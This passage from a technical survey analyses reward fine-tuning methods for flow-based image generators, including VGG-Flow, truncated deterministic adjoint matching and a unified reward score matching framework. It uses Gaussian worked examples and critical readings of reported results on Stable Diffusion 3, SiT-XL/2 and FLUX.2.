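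VGG-Flow's bound on the KL divergence contains two terms besides the steering cost. Training omits both because one takes a lot of computation to estimate. These terms can matter even in simple cases. In the normal example with the linear reward, the steering cost ½∫u² dt is 0.79/λ², while the KL divergence is 1.23/λ². In Adjoint Matching, by contrast, the control cost is always at least as large as the KL divergence between the distributions of finished pictures.

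Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that the fine-tuned distribution approximates the KL-regularised one well only when λ is relatively small. The linear example does not support this, because the gap between the two means is 0.57/λ, which grows as λ falls. With a reward that has a single best sample, such as −2x², both distributions concentrate on that sample as λ approaches zero, but in that limit the base model has no influence.

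### Three losses and a starting guess

VGG-Flow trains two networks, the velocity network v_θ and a value-gradient network g_φ. With the signs and scaling used here, the losses average the following quantities over states from the current model's paths.

- **Matching:** |v_θ − v_base − g_φ|², which trains the velocity network to follow the estimated value gradient.
- **Consistency:** |∂g_φ/∂t + (∇g_φ)ᵀ(v_base + g_φ) + (∇v_base)ᵀg_φ|², which trains the value gradients at different times to agree.
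- **Boundary:** |g_φ(x₁, 1) − ∇r(x₁)/λ|², which ties the value gradient of a finished picture to the reward.

The matching loss updates only θ, while the consistency and boundary losses update only φ. The boundary loss is necessary because a network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the consistency equation perfectly. Liu and colleagues give the boundary loss a weight of 10,000.

As in ∇-GFlowNet, the value-gradient network starts from the reward gradient of the one-step prediction x̂₁ and learns a correction ν_φ:

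g_φ(x, t) = γ_t·∇_x r(x̂₁(x, t))/λ + ν_φ(x, t), with γ_t = t²

Tiny weights in the last layers of the correction network make the correction start near zero. At t = 1 the guess is exact, and the boundary loss only has to keep the correction at zero there. In their formula for the guess, Liu and colleagues treat the velocity inside x̂₁ as a constant. The reward's gradient then passes from the prediction to the noisy state unchanged, with no backward pass through the velocity network. (Lee and colleagues describe the method as including the derivative of the prediction.)

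In the normal example, the guess is t²/λ, while the correct value gradient is 1/(λ√D). At t = 0.5, the guess is 0.25/λ and the correct gradient is 1.41/λ, so the correction has to supply most of the value gradient. If the correction stayed at zero, the model would shift its samples by only 0.41/λ, which is about a quarter of the optimal shift of 1.57/λ and less than half of the tilted distribution's shift of 1/λ. Including the derivative of the prediction would increase the model's shift only to 0.43/λ.

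This appears to be close to what happens in practice. Lee and colleagues measured the correction network's output in the original code and found it negligible next to the reward gradient. Their 2026 redesign of VGG-Flow removes the network. Liu and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this finding, since the reward rose faster when they replaced γ_t = t² with γ_t = t. If the correction network had learned the true value gradient, it would have cancelled any difference between the schedules. Without a correction, the linear schedule would shift the samples in the normal example by 0.62/λ instead of 0.41/λ. The two schedules gave nearly identical trade-offs between reward, diversity and prior preservation, which suggests the schedule mainly affects the speed of training.

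### Finite-difference shortcuts

The consistency loss contains derivatives of both networks with respect to the noisy image, and training on it would mean differentiating those derivatives again. To save time and memory, Liu and colleagues replace them with finite differences. To estimate (∇v_base)ᵀg, for example, they evaluate the base network at two slightly shifted states and compute

[v_base(x + εg, t) − v_base(x − εg, t)]/(2ε),

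where ε is a small number. They also treat the shifts as constants, so that no second-order gradients arise.

The formula above estimates (∇v_base)g, without the transpose. The products with and without the transpose are equal if the Jacobian is symmetric. The Jacobian of an exact flow matching velocity is symmetric because, on the straight path, the velocity equals x/t plus a multiple of the score, and the score's Jacobian is a matrix of second derivatives. A trained network's Jacobian is only approximately symmetric. The term with ∇g_φ relies on the same symmetry, but the method doesn't force the correction network's output to be the gradient of any function.

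The printed formula for ∂g/∂t has a more serious problem. It moves the state along the velocity as well as advancing the time, so it already includes the change in g due to the sample's movement, which the next term in the loss adds again. This may be only a misprint, and it would make no difference in the linear example, where g is the same at every state. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using finite differences and omitting second-order gradients "inevitably" introduce biases, but report that the approximation works well.

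### One round of training

Each round starts with a batch of 32 paths sampled from the current ODE. As in ∇-GFlowNet, training divides each path into five equal parts and uses one step from each, so it uses 5 of the 20 steps. Using 10 steps instead made no significant difference. For each batch, Liu and colleagues clip the reward gradients at the 80th percentile of their sizes, so that a few large gradients cannot dominate an update. They train only LoRA weights in the attention layers and use no samples from earlier rounds.

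VGG-Flow needs less computation per round than Adjoint Matching, which runs a backward pass through the base model at every step of the path. VGG-Flow uses reward gradients and a few extra network evaluations at the five chosen steps. However, Lee and colleagues found that the full method needs roughly twice as much GPU memory as a version without the second network. The official code, *VGG-Flow* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), includes an example run on two A100 GPUs.

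### Results on Stable Diffusion 3

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 for 400 updates with each method, using three random seeds per experiment. They used the same kinds of prompts as for ∇-GFlowNet for Aesthetic Score and HPSv2, and prompts from Pick-a-Pic for PickScore. VGG-Flow-PMP is a variant with the same deterministic objective that solves the adjoint equation along each path instead of using a value-gradient network. The equation follows from Pontryagin's maximum principle (PMP), a result in control theory. Each cell shows reward, diversity multiplied by 100, and FID from the base model.

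| Method | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.99 / 23.12 / 212 | 0.280 / 22.42 / 558 | 21.81 / 27.81 / 589 |
| ReFL | 10.00 / 5.59 / 1,338 | 0.387 / 14.08 / 1,195 | 23.19 / 17.71 / 997 |
| DRaFT | 9.54 / 7.78 / 1,518 | 0.376 / 15.05 / 1,177 | 23.00 / 19.03 / 968 |
| Adjoint Matching | 6.87 / 22.34 / 465 | 0.359 / 14.11 / 1,246 | 22.78 / 19.70 / 1,033 |
| VGG-Flow-PMP | 7.52 / 11.17 / 1,170 | 0.357 / 15.36 / 1,195 | 22.10 / 16.78 / 1,148 |
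| VGG-Flow | 8.24 / 22.12 / 375 | 0.386 / 18.40 / 1,161 | 23.21 / 20.93 / 1,058 |

The Aesthetic Score results are the best evidence for VGG-Flow, which raised the score by 2.25 points while losing only 4% of the base model's diversity. ReFL and DRaFT reached higher scores, but their images had largely collapsed by then. Liu and colleagues therefore plotted the trade-offs for checkpoints saved every five updates, and report that VGG-Flow had better diversity and FID than the other methods at equal reward.

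On HPSv2, VGG-Flow reached nearly the same reward as ReFL with clearly higher diversity. But its FID rose from 558 to 1,161, slightly below ReFL's 1,195, so the fine-tuned model was far from the base model.

The results with PickScore are mixed. VGG-Flow has the highest diversity of the fine-tuned models, but DRaFT and ReFL both have a lower FID. DRaFT's somewhat lower reward could explain its lower FID, but ReFL's reward of 23.19 is nearly equal to VGG-Flow's 23.21, so ReFL stayed closer to the base model, as measured by FID, at about the same reward. The claim that VGG-Flow preserves the base model better than direct backpropagation therefore depends heavily on the experiment with Aesthetic Score.

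Three seeds may also understate how much the results vary. When Lee and colleagues tested VGG-Flow, its results varied more from seed to seed than those of any other baseline. As with ∇-GFlowNet, the VGG-Flow experiments include no quality measure independent of the training reward.

### How fair the comparison with Adjoint Matching is

VGG-Flow has a higher reward than Adjoint Matching in all three experiments, but the two methods ran with very different settings.

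| Setting | VGG-Flow | Adjoint Matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1/λ for Aesthetic Score | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/λ for HPSv2 | 30,000,000 | 300,000 |
| 1/λ for PickScore | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Very large gradients | clips them | drops the sample |

Liu and colleagues chose each method's learning rate for fast, stable training, and set λ for Adjoint Matching by following the procedure in its paper. A reward weight 10 to 100 times smaller would probably still slow the rise in reward. Dropping samples with large gradients may slow it further, by removing the pictures for which the reward model gives the strongest signal.

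These differences do not explain why Adjoint Matching also moved further from the base model on two of the three rewards. On HPSv2, it had the highest FID and nearly the lowest diversity of all the methods, despite its much smaller weight on the reward. One possible reason is that it trained with too few steps. Liu and colleagues describe a 20-step sampler throughout their paper, and in the original Adjoint Matching experiments, the base model failed completely with 20 steps of memoryless noise. If Adjoint Matching also trained with only 20 steps here, it was at a severe disadvantage. However, Domingo-Enrich, the lead author of the Adjoint Matching paper, is also an author of the VGG-Flow paper, so a careless set-up is less likely.

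Comparing VGG-Flow with VGG-Flow-PMP avoids the difference between ODE and SDE. The PMP variant did worse on all nine measures in the table, which Liu and colleagues attribute to errors that accumulate while solving the adjoint equation. Another possible explanation is VGG-Flow's attenuated starting guess. In the normal example, the exact adjoint equation gives a shift of 1.57/λ, while the guess without a correction gives 0.41/λ. VGG-Flow may therefore preserve the base model better partly because it underestimates the value gradient, particularly in the early steps. The PMP variant also used a learning rate 5 to 10 times lower. On PickScore, its reward had a standard deviation of 3.61 across seeds, so at least one run probably failed.

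### The role of the temperature

Liu and colleagues trained with Aesthetic Score as the reward, setting 1/λ to 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. The reward rose at a speed roughly proportional to 1/λ. Higher values generally reduced diversity and prior preservation. When compared at equal reward, higher values worsened FID but did not significantly change diversity. The notes to the official code recommend 1/λ as the main setting for balancing reward against preservation.

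As with ∇-GFlowNet, these temperatures are so low that the model probably stops far short of its target. In the normal-distribution example, moving a number by one standard deviation adds 1/π to the penalty, so at 1/λ = 50,000 one extra point on Aesthetic Score would offset the penalty for moving about 157,000 independent numbers that far.

Much of the prior preservation in the results must therefore come from stopping after 400 updates. Liu and colleagues say that their settings, which they chose for fast convergence on limited hardware, are in theory more prone to mode collapse. They also list not testing better network designs as a limitation.

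### Estimating the value gradient with a flow map

Mammadov and colleagues solve the same deterministic problem without a correction network. They start from a flow map, a network trained to jump directly from a state at one time to the state the ODE would reach later. Two jumps take a noisy state to a finished picture, and one backward pass through them gives an unbiased estimate of the value gradient under the current control.

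Mammadov and colleagues then train the fine-tuned velocity by regression on this estimate, as in VGG-Flow. They prove that if the regression is exact, a round of training cannot lower the objective. They first tried backpropagating through the objective directly, but the flow map learned to raise the reward with its long jumps while the underlying velocity did not learn the corresponding change.

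In text-to-image experiments, the method matched the reward of first-order baselines with up to 47 times less computation, and that of zeroth-order baselines with up to 280 times less. Much of this reduction comes from the flow map, which jumps along paths that other methods simulate at length, so the method requires a base model already trained to make these jumps. The fine-tuned model can still generate images in a few steps.

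## Truncated deterministic adjoint matching

Guo and colleagues solve the same kind of deterministic control problem as VGG-Flow, but without a value-gradient network. Like VGG-Flow-PMP, their method generates images with the ODE and solves the lean adjoint equation backward along each path, starting from g(1) = ∇r(x₁)/λ. They then train the velocity change, v_θ − v_base, to match a control computed from g. They compute the adjoint and the loss only on the last few steps of each path, and they allow penalties other than the squared norm of the control.

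### The case for dropping the noise

Guo and colleagues accept losing the tilted distribution because its guarantee assumes infinitely small steps, while training uses only a few dozen steps. With so few steps, the very large early noise has to be clipped. They also think this noise wastes exploration on states where the reward signal is weakest.

They tested this on SiT-XL/2, a flow-based model that generates 256 × 256 images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They ran stochastic adjoint matching with the memoryless schedule and with two schedules whose noise stays bounded, σ² = 1 − t and σ² = sin²(πt). The bounded schedules are biased in theory, but sin²(πt) gave the best reward and the most varied samples. With 50 steps, numerical error can evidently matter more than the bias. However, the best schedule still included noise, so the test does not show that training should be done without it.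 *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) had also used a deterministic variant for practical reasons.

Dropping the noise also simplifies the adjoint. The terms that the lean adjoint omits average to zero at the optimum when the sampler is random. For an ODE they are exactly zero on every optimal path, so g is the value gradient itself and not a noisy estimate of it. Domingo-Enrich and Han (2026), in *Adjoint Matching through the Lens of the Stochastic Maximum Principle*, explain that in classical control theory the adjoint equation for a random system contains an unknown noise term, which one has to solve for together with the adjoint. Without noise, one can simulate forward, solve the adjoint backward, improve the control and repeat. But this is not a strong reason to give up the noise, because they also prove that training on the lean Adjoint Matching loss is a continuous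 version of this procedure that avoids the unknown term.

The deterministic problem has its own weakness, because the maximum principle gives only a necessary condition for the best control. Suppose the base model produces N(0, 1) and the reward rises steeply from 0 to 2 around x = 1.28. Most samples end where the reward is flat, so their adjoint is zero and applying no control satisfies the condition, even when moving them up the slope would improve the objective. With a random sampler, some paths from the same states end on the slope, and their large gradients train the model to move samples toward higher reward.

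### Where on the path the control is strongest

The argument for skipping early steps rests on a Gaussian calculation. Let the data follow N(0, 1) and the starting noise have standard deviation s. On the straight path, the noisy state has variance

D(t) = (1 − t)²s² + t².

The normal example for VGG-Flow is the case s = 1, and the adjoint has the same form for any s:

g(t) = g(1)/√D(t).

The control is therefore strongest where D is smallest, at t* = s²/(1 + s²). For s = 5, t* is 0.96, and the control at t = 0 is a fifth of its maximum. Guo and colleagues conclude that the useful control concentrates late in sampling.

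That conclusion depends on the noise being more spread out than the data. With s = 1 the peak is at t = 0.5, and with s below 1 it is earlier. In natural images the ratio varies from feature to feature because, as Beyler and Bach point out, coarse structure varies much more than fine detail, while the noise is equally strong at every scale. The table gives the Gaussian formula's results for directions with different amounts of variation, using a linear reward and the quadratic penalty.

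| Spread of the data relative to the noise | Time of strongest control | Control at t = 0, relative to its peak | Share of the total shift made after t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (fine detail) | 0.96 | 20% | 57% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 71% | 16% |
| 5 (coarse structure) | 0.04 | 98% | 3% |

The calculation supports late control for texture and finish, but for layout and content it points to the earliest steps.

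Guo and colleagues also measured the control that SiT-XL/2 had learned at each step. Even after 250 updates, the network's output had changed less at steps before about t = 0.3 than at later ones. The optimal control need not be small where the network has changed little. In the full deterministic run with the quadratic penalty, the learned control collapsed near t = 1, although the optimal control there equals ∇r/λ. Training was therefore far from the optimum, and the measured control is weak evidence of which steps matter.

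Experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that neglecting early steps can seriously hurt results. They found that successful first-order methods put most of their weight on late steps, where one-step predictions are reliable. Tests that mainly reward attractive images had hidden the harm. When they trained on a newer version of HPSv2 with GenEval's prompts, which ask for particular objects and arrangements, the original designs did much worse. Giving the early steps more weight and using the reward gradient of the finished picture made the reward rise substantially faster. The adjoint method does not rely on one-step predictions, so there is less reason to neglect the early steps when using it.

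### What truncation leaves out

The truncated method still generates the full image, but it carries the reward gradient back through only the last n steps and trains only on the states at those steps.

With n = 1 and the quadratic penalty, the method is close to DRaFT-1. Gradient descent on ½|v_θ − v_base − g|² moves the weights along

(∇_θ v_θ)ᵀ[g − (v_θ − v_base)],

where g is approximately ∇r/λ this close to the end. DRaFT-1 moves them along (∇_θ v_θ)ᵀ∇r, up to a constant. The one-step method therefore adds a pull towards the base velocity, which grows as the model departs from it. At the very first update the two directions nearly coincide.

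The pull acts only at the steps used in training. Beyler and Bach object that leaving early steps out of the loss does not keep the model unchanged there, because the same network is used at every step. Their weighted method penalizes early changes heavily, but it has to process the whole path.

In the normal example, with base N(0, 1), r(x) = x and 20 equal steps, the full deterministic control shifts the samples by 1.57/λ. The same control applied only at the last step would shift them by 0.05/λ. Any further shift has to come from changes that spread to earlier steps through the shared weights, and neither the objective nor the penalty controls those changes. Dropping the noise already prevents the method from reaching the tilted distribution, and truncation prevents it from reaching the deterministic target as well.

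### Penalties that even out the control

For a general penalty f(|u|), the best control at each moment maximises g·u − f(|u|). It points in the direction of g, and its size satisfies f′(|u|) = |g|. Guo and colleagues use f(|u|) = |u|^p/p, which gives

|u| = |g|^(1/(p−1)).

With p = 2 the control equals g, as in VGG-Flow. Higher powers compress the differences. Take a reward scale (1/λ) of 1 and adjoints of size 4 and 0.5:

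| Penalty | Control for adjoint 4 | Control for adjoint 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, p = 2 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Fourth-order, p = 4 | 1.59 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Sixth-order, p = 6 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 1.5 |

In the Gaussian calculation with s = 5, the sixth-order penalty raises the control at t = 0 from 20% of its maximum to 72%. The peak stays in the same place, but the signal is strong over more of the path. The penalty also compresses differences between images, so a few very large reward gradients can no longer dominate a batch. Part of any benefit may come from this effect, which resembles gradient clipping.

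Domingo-Enrich and Han prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal control is also the only stationary point of adjoint matching with noise and any convex penalty. However, only the quadratic penalty equals a KL divergence over paths. Even with memoryless noise, a fourth-order penalty would not generally lead to the tilted distribution.

### SiT-XL/2: fewer steps, higher scores

Guo and colleagues evaluated the fine-tuned SiT models on 2,000 images, two for each ImageNet class, with the class name as the prompt. They trained on seven L40S GPUs and generated each image in 50 steps.

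| Method | Steps trained | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.183 | −0.658 | – |
| DRaFT-1 | last 1 | 0.296 | 0.266 | 26.7 |
| ReFL | one of the last 10 | 0.297 | 0.282 | 26.4 |
| Stochastic, quadratic | all 50 | 0.279 | −0.084 | 83.8 |
| Stochastic, quadratic | last 10 | 0.319 | 0.491 | 47.6 |
| Deterministic, quadratic | all 50 | 0.290 | 0.185 | 83.8 |
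| Deterministic, quadratic | last 1 | 0.266 | 0.116 | 39.2 |
| Deterministic, quadratic | last 10 | 0.316 | 0.450 | 47.3 |
| Deterministic, fourth-order | last 10 | 0.328 | 0.574 | 47.3 |
| Deterministic, sixth-order | last 10 | 0.329 | 0.535 | 47.7 |

Truncating stochastic adjoint matching to ten steps cut the time per update by 43% and raised HPSv2 from 0.279 to 0.319. Truncation raised the deterministic version's HPSv2 by less, from 0.290 to 0.316. At ten steps the two versions score almost the same and take the same time, so the improvement comes from truncation and not from dropping the noise. An ODE could save time by generating images in fewer steps, but these runs did not use fewer steps.

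Truncation reduces computation and, surprisingly, gives a better model. Guo and colleagues believe that the useful reward signal is concentrated near the end of sampling and that early adjoints are fragile. The scores partly support this account. Training on the last 10, 12, 15 or 20 steps of the stochastic sampler gave HPSv2 scores between 0.317 and 0.319, so the damage comes from including the first 30 steps. Why including them hurts is conjecture. Errors in the base model's Jacobian may build up as the gradient is propagated backward, or large early errors may outweigh the late ones when all 50 steps share one clipped update.

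Another possible explanation is that the full method had not trained for long enough, as the collapse of its control near t = 1 suggests. If so, the table shows which method improves fastest but not which would perform best after longer training. Preference scores may also depend more on visual polish than on content, which would favour training the late steps regardless of what happens in the early ones.

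The reward scale had little effect. With the sixth-order penalty, Guo and colleagues tried scales of 10¹¹, 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹. The prescribed control is 40 times larger at the largest scale than at the smallest, but HPSv2 stayed between 0.327 and 0.329. If the model had reached its prescribed control, HPSv2 would be unlikely to vary so little, so here too the stopping point probably limits the change more than the penalty does.

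### FLUX.2: what happens to diversity

The second experiment used FLUX.2-Klein-4B, a text-to-image flow model from Black Forest Labs that needs only one network evaluation per step because guidance is built into its weights. Guo and colleagues trained each method on HPSv2 for 500 updates, with 20 steps per image, then generated six images for each test prompt.

They measured diversity with LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, between images for the same prompt. To measure how much of the base model's range survived, they computed recall and coverage on CLIP features. Recall, as defined in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), is the fraction of base images that lie in at least one of a set of spheres. Each sphere is centred on a fine-tuned image and reaches its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other fine-tuned images. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020),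 in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, showed that a few outliers can inflate recall, because isolated images get huge spheres. Their alternative, coverage, uses spheres around the base images and measures how many contain at least one fine-tuned image.

Two large samples from the same distribution have an expected coverage of 0.969 with five neighbours, and smaller samples score slightly higher. Even a perfectly tilted model would score lower, since it is meant to differ from the base. Neither measure shows whether the remaining kinds of image appear in the right proportions.

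| Method | Steps trained | HPSv2 | LPIPS | Coverage | Recall | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.290 | 0.505 | – | – | – |
| DRaFT-1 | last 1 | 0.458 | 0.401 | 0.080 | 0.010 | 24.7 |
| ReFL | one of the last 5 | 0.466 | 0.431 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 24.1 |
| Quadratic | last 1 | 0.413 | 0.448 | 0.376 | 0.129 | 32.2 |
| Fourth-order | last 1 | 0.449 | 0.420 | 0.204 | 0.037 | 32.2 |
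| Sixth-order | last 1 | 0.470 | 0.424 | 0.139 | 0.012 | 32.2 |
| Quadratic | last 3 | 0.422 | 0.454 | 0.306 | 0.057 | 65.3 |
| Fourth-order | last 3 | 0.449 | 0.432 | 0.224 | 0.042 | 65.3 |
| Sixth-order | last 3 | 0.422 | 0.450 | 0.396 | 0.083 | 65.3 |
| Quadratic | all 20 | 0.382 | 0.449 | 0.262 | 0.106 | 345.5 |

One-step training takes less than a tenth as long as the full method and only 30% longer than DRaFT-1. The time grows almost exactly linearly with the number of trained steps, at about 16.5 seconds per step plus a fixed 16 seconds. Despite its longer training time, the full method had a lower HPSv2 score and lower coverage after 500 updates than the one-step quadratic version.

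That quadratic version achieved 73% of DRaFT-1's gain in HPSv2 and had almost five times its coverage, though some of the difference in coverage reflects the smaller gain. The sixth-order one-step version and ReFL are a fairer comparison because their rewards are nearly equal, at 0.470 and 0.466. The adjoint method still has higher coverage, 0.139 to 0.047, but ReFL has slightly higher LPIPS. At nearly equal reward, the truncated method therefore kept more of the base model's range without making the images for a single prompt more varied. Even at its best coverage, 0.396, about 60% of the base images have no fine-tuned image nearby.

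The settings also interact in ways that can't be predicted from the theory. With one trained step, going from the quadratic to the sixth-order penalty raised the reward and cut coverage by more than half. With three steps, the same change left the reward at 0.422 and raised coverage from 0.306 to 0.396. The method avoids most of the computation in adjoint matching, but how much diversity remains depends on the number of trained steps, the penalty and the stopping point. Users have to tune these by experiment because there is no known target distribution to compare the results with.

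### Cutting the cost while keeping the target

Computation can be reduced without making this trade. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* keeps the tilted distribution as its target and replaces the base drift in the control problem with a scalar multiple of the state. The Jacobian of this drift is a scalar times the identity, so carrying the gradient back to any time takes one multiplication. The new drift alone would produce a normal distribution instead of the base model's images, so the method adds the difference between the two distributions' scores to the reward gradient at the finished image. The optimal process is then provably the same as in Adjoint Matching.

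The method can also generate training images with a 10-step ODE and then add noise to them to obtain the intermediate states. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, adjoint calculation time fell from 34.7 to 0.4 seconds per update, and the time to generate training paths fell from 16.7 to 4.5 seconds. The method reached a PickScore of 23.16 in 16 GPU-hours, while Adjoint Matching reached 23.00 in 64.

The guarantee holds at the optimum but not during training. Adding noise to finished images gives the correct intermediate states only once the model is optimal, and the practical estimate of the base model's score is biased. The main comparison measures preference and prompt alignment but not diversity, so it does not show whether a method that keeps the target distribution in theory preserves more of the base model's diversity than a well-tuned truncated method.

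## What the methods share and where they differ

Lee and colleagues showed that many of the training rules derived from GFlowNets, optimal control and policy gradients are versions of one regression, which they call reward score matching. This regression moves the model's score towards the base model's score plus an estimate of the value gradient. The methods differ in how they estimate the value gradient, how much weight they give each time step, and how they limit the size of an update.

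### One regression

A denoising step draws the next state x′ from a normal distribution with variance τ². The mean is a multiple of the current state x plus Ω·s(x), where s is the score and the coefficient Ω depends on the sampler. The means for the fine-tuned model, with score s_θ, and the base model, with score s_base, therefore differ by Ω(s_θ − s_base).

∇-GFlowNet's forward loss compares (μ_θ − μ_base)/τ² with an estimate ĝ of the value gradient at x′. Substituting the scores gives

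|Ω(s_θ − s_base)/τ² − ĝ|² = (Ω²/τ⁴)·|s_θ − (s_base + (τ²/Ω)·ĝ)|²,

which is a regression on the score.

A policy gradient with a KL penalty leads to the same form. If the sampler drew noise ε at a step, the reward moves the step's mean along r·ε/τ, and the penalty pulls it back along λ(μ_θ − μ_base)/τ². On average, the two balance when

s_θ − s_base = (τ/(λΩ))·E[r·ε].

Stein's identity is E[h(ε)·ε] = E[∇h(ε)], where ε is standard normal noise and h is a smooth function. Since x′ = μ_θ + τε, the average of r·ε equals τ times the average gradient of the reward expected from x′, taken with respect to x′. Averaging the product of reward and noise therefore estimates a gradient without differentiating the reward.

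The general loss is

C₁(t)·[|s_θ − (s_base + γ_t·ĝ)|² + C₂(t)·|s_θ − s_old|²].

Here γ_t weights the value gradient at time t, C₁ weights the whole step, and C₂ limits how far the model moves from its previous version. The other methods fit as follows.

| Method | Estimate of the value gradient | Weight over time | Restraint on update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇-GFlowNet | reward gradient of the one-step prediction from the next state | near zero at noisy steps | penalty on changes in the noise estimate |
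| VGG-Flow | reward gradient of the one-step prediction from the current state | low at noisy steps | none |
| ReFL | the same, without the derivative of the prediction | late steps only | none |
| DRaFT-K | reward gradient of the finished picture, backpropagated to the step | last K steps only | none |
| Adjoint Matching | reward gradient of the finished picture, carried back by the lean adjoint | equal weight on the estimate | none |
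| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO | final reward times the step's noise | set by the sampler | clipping and a term from the old model |

The fit for clipped policy gradients relies on the approximation ρ − 1 ≈ log ρ, which is accurate when clipping keeps the ratio ρ near 1. Expanding log ρ produces the term with s_old, where C₂ equals the advantage divided by λ. For an image with a below-average reward, C₂ is negative, so the term pushes the model away from its previous version. When the advantages in a group average to zero, it must therefore be mainly clipping that keeps the model close to its previous version.

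Lee and colleagues exclude preference training on fixed data, such as DPO, from their framework and find DiffusionNFT closely related but not identical. They also don't list relative trajectory balance, but its on-policy gradient fits the framework because it equals the gradient of REINFORCE with a KL penalty. Its off-policy form multiplies the gradient at each step by a residual computed over the whole path, whichever model generated that path.

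### The same form with different targets

The methods can share a loss and still have different optima. For DRaFT and ReFL, the KL penalty in the derivation is optional. Without it, λ is zero and the regression target is infinite. The update is still well defined, but it only pushes the model towards higher reward, without pulling it towards the base model.

The noise schedule matters too. Lee and colleagues write the optimal correction both as ∇V at the current state and as τ²/Ω times the average ∇V at the next state. With very small steps the two gradients coincide, so the expressions agree only if τ² = Ω, which is the memoryless schedule from Adjoint Matching. For Flow-GRPO's noise with a = 0.7, τ²/Ω is 0.39, not 1.

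Part of VGG-Flow's weighting in the common loss comes from solving a different control problem. Its optimal velocity change is ∇U, the gradient for the deterministic problem, whereas the tilted distribution requires η_t·∇V. On the straight path, converting VGG-Flow's starting guess from velocity to score gives the reward gradient a weight of t³/(1 − t), which is 0.25 at t = 0.5 and 7.3 at t = 0.9.

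Many policy-gradient implementations also differ from the ideal in how they handle the KL penalty. They estimate the gradient of the expected reward and add the current step's penalty separately, leaving out how that step affects later penalties. DPOK does this for efficiency. Lee and colleagues call the value that omits later penalties "hard" and the value that includes them "soft". The soft value leads to the tilted distribution.

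The gradient of the expected reward can differ greatly from the correct value gradient. In the normal example with r(x) = −2x², λ = 1 and a signal fraction of 0.25, the correct value gradient is −0.25x. If the model already samples from the tilted distribution, the gradient of the expected reward is only −0.0625x, so an update based on it would move the model away from the correct answer. Subtracting the later penalties from the reward removes this error. Relative trajectory balance already includes these penalties in its residual.

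### Why the reward of an average picture misleads

First-order methods that use the one-step prediction evaluate the reward at an average of possible pictures, which can give the wrong gradient. Suppose the base model produces only two finished samples, −1 and +1, each half the time. The reward is r(x) = −(x² − 1)², which is 0 for both samples and negative between them, as a reward for sharp pictures could be. Both samples have the same reward, so the tilted distribution equals the base distribution and the correct value gradient is zero everywhere.

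For a noisy state x = 0.5 at signal fraction 0.25, the predicted sample is the average of the samples that could have produced it, tanh(0.5·x/0.75) ≈ 0.32. This prediction has reward −0.80, and the gradient of that reward with respect to x is 0.69, so a method that treats the prediction as the final sample pushes the state towards +1. The reward is low because the outcome is uncertain, not because the outcome would be bad. At signal fraction 0.9, the prediction from a typical state is practically +1 or −1, and the false gradient vanishes.

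∇-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow reduce this error by giving noisy steps little weight. Lee and colleagues found that ∇-GFlowNet's correction network, like VGG-Flow's, contributes almost nothing. They attribute this to the loss that pushes the correction to zero on finished pictures, combined with too little guidance at intermediate times.

Policy gradients avoid this problem because they score finished pictures, but their estimates of the correction can have high variance. With K independent continuations from a state, the variance is roughly (τ/(λΩ))²/K, if the normalised rewards have the same spread at every step. On the straight path with Flow-GRPO's noise and equal time steps, it is proportional to t/(1 − t). It is therefore 81 times larger at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.1, because a late step adds so little noise that its effect on the reward is hard to detect.

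One-step reward gradients have low variance but are badly biased early in the path. Reward values from finished pictures give an unbiased estimate of the hard value gradient, but the estimate becomes very noisy late in the path. Full backpropagation from the finished picture avoids the blur of one-step predictions, but it needs the whole chain of derivatives, which still takes a lot of computation with Adjoint Matching.

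Lee and colleagues measured these errors in a two-dimensional problem with a known answer, using a mixture of three Gaussians as the base distribution. The one-step estimate was severely biased at noisy steps, even though the reward was linear. With several clusters, averaging exp(r/λ) favours the cluster with the highest reward, and evaluating the linear reward at the average does not capture this.

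Completing the generation removed the bias but required many samples. With few samples, stopping early and scoring a prediction of the final output could be more accurate despite its bias, especially for zeroth-order estimates, because the prediction averages out some of the randomness. Subtracting the mean reward reduced the error without requiring more samples.

### Redesigning ∇-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow

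Lee and colleagues keep the low-variance reward gradient of first-order methods but compute it on the finished image. They use ∇r(x₁) as the direction for every earlier state on the same path, without backpropagating it through the denoising steps. They compare this heuristic to score distillation, a technique for training 3D models with image generators. In the example with two samples, it gives the correct gradient of zero because the reward is flat at −1 and +1.

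The redesign is in effect Adjoint Matching without the backward calculation. The heuristic introduces its own bias because it treats a change in the noisy state as an equal change in the finished picture. In the normal example with the curved reward, it omits the factor of one half that the lean adjoint applies at signal fraction 0.25. The average gradient is therefore −0.5x, twice the correct value, even after the model has learned the tilted distribution.

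The redesign also gives noisy steps more weight. In VGG-Flow, it replaces t² with t/2, which strengthens the reward signal before t = 0.5 and weakens it afterwards. In the normal example with r(x) = x, the redesigned method would shift samples by 0.31/λ, compared with 0.41/λ for the original guess and 1.57/λ for the optimal deterministic control. So the new weighting does not bring the method closer to that optimum, at least for a linear reward. Any benefit must come from better directions and from learning more at the early steps.

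Finally, they removed the correction networks and ∇-GFlowNet's reverse loss. In their tests on Aesthetic Score, removing the networks shortened training without worsening the trade-off between reward and preservation. Training became unstable when the reverse loss was weighted heavily enough to have an effect, and it failed without the forward loss. Reusing images from earlier rounds made ∇-GFlowNet's trade-off worse.

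On GenEval's prompts, with HPSv2.1 (a later version of HPSv2) as the reward, the redesigns learned faster per GPU-hour on both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Stable Diffusion 1.5, while staying competitively close to the base model. Lee and colleagues plot these gains as curves and give no overall speed-up factor.

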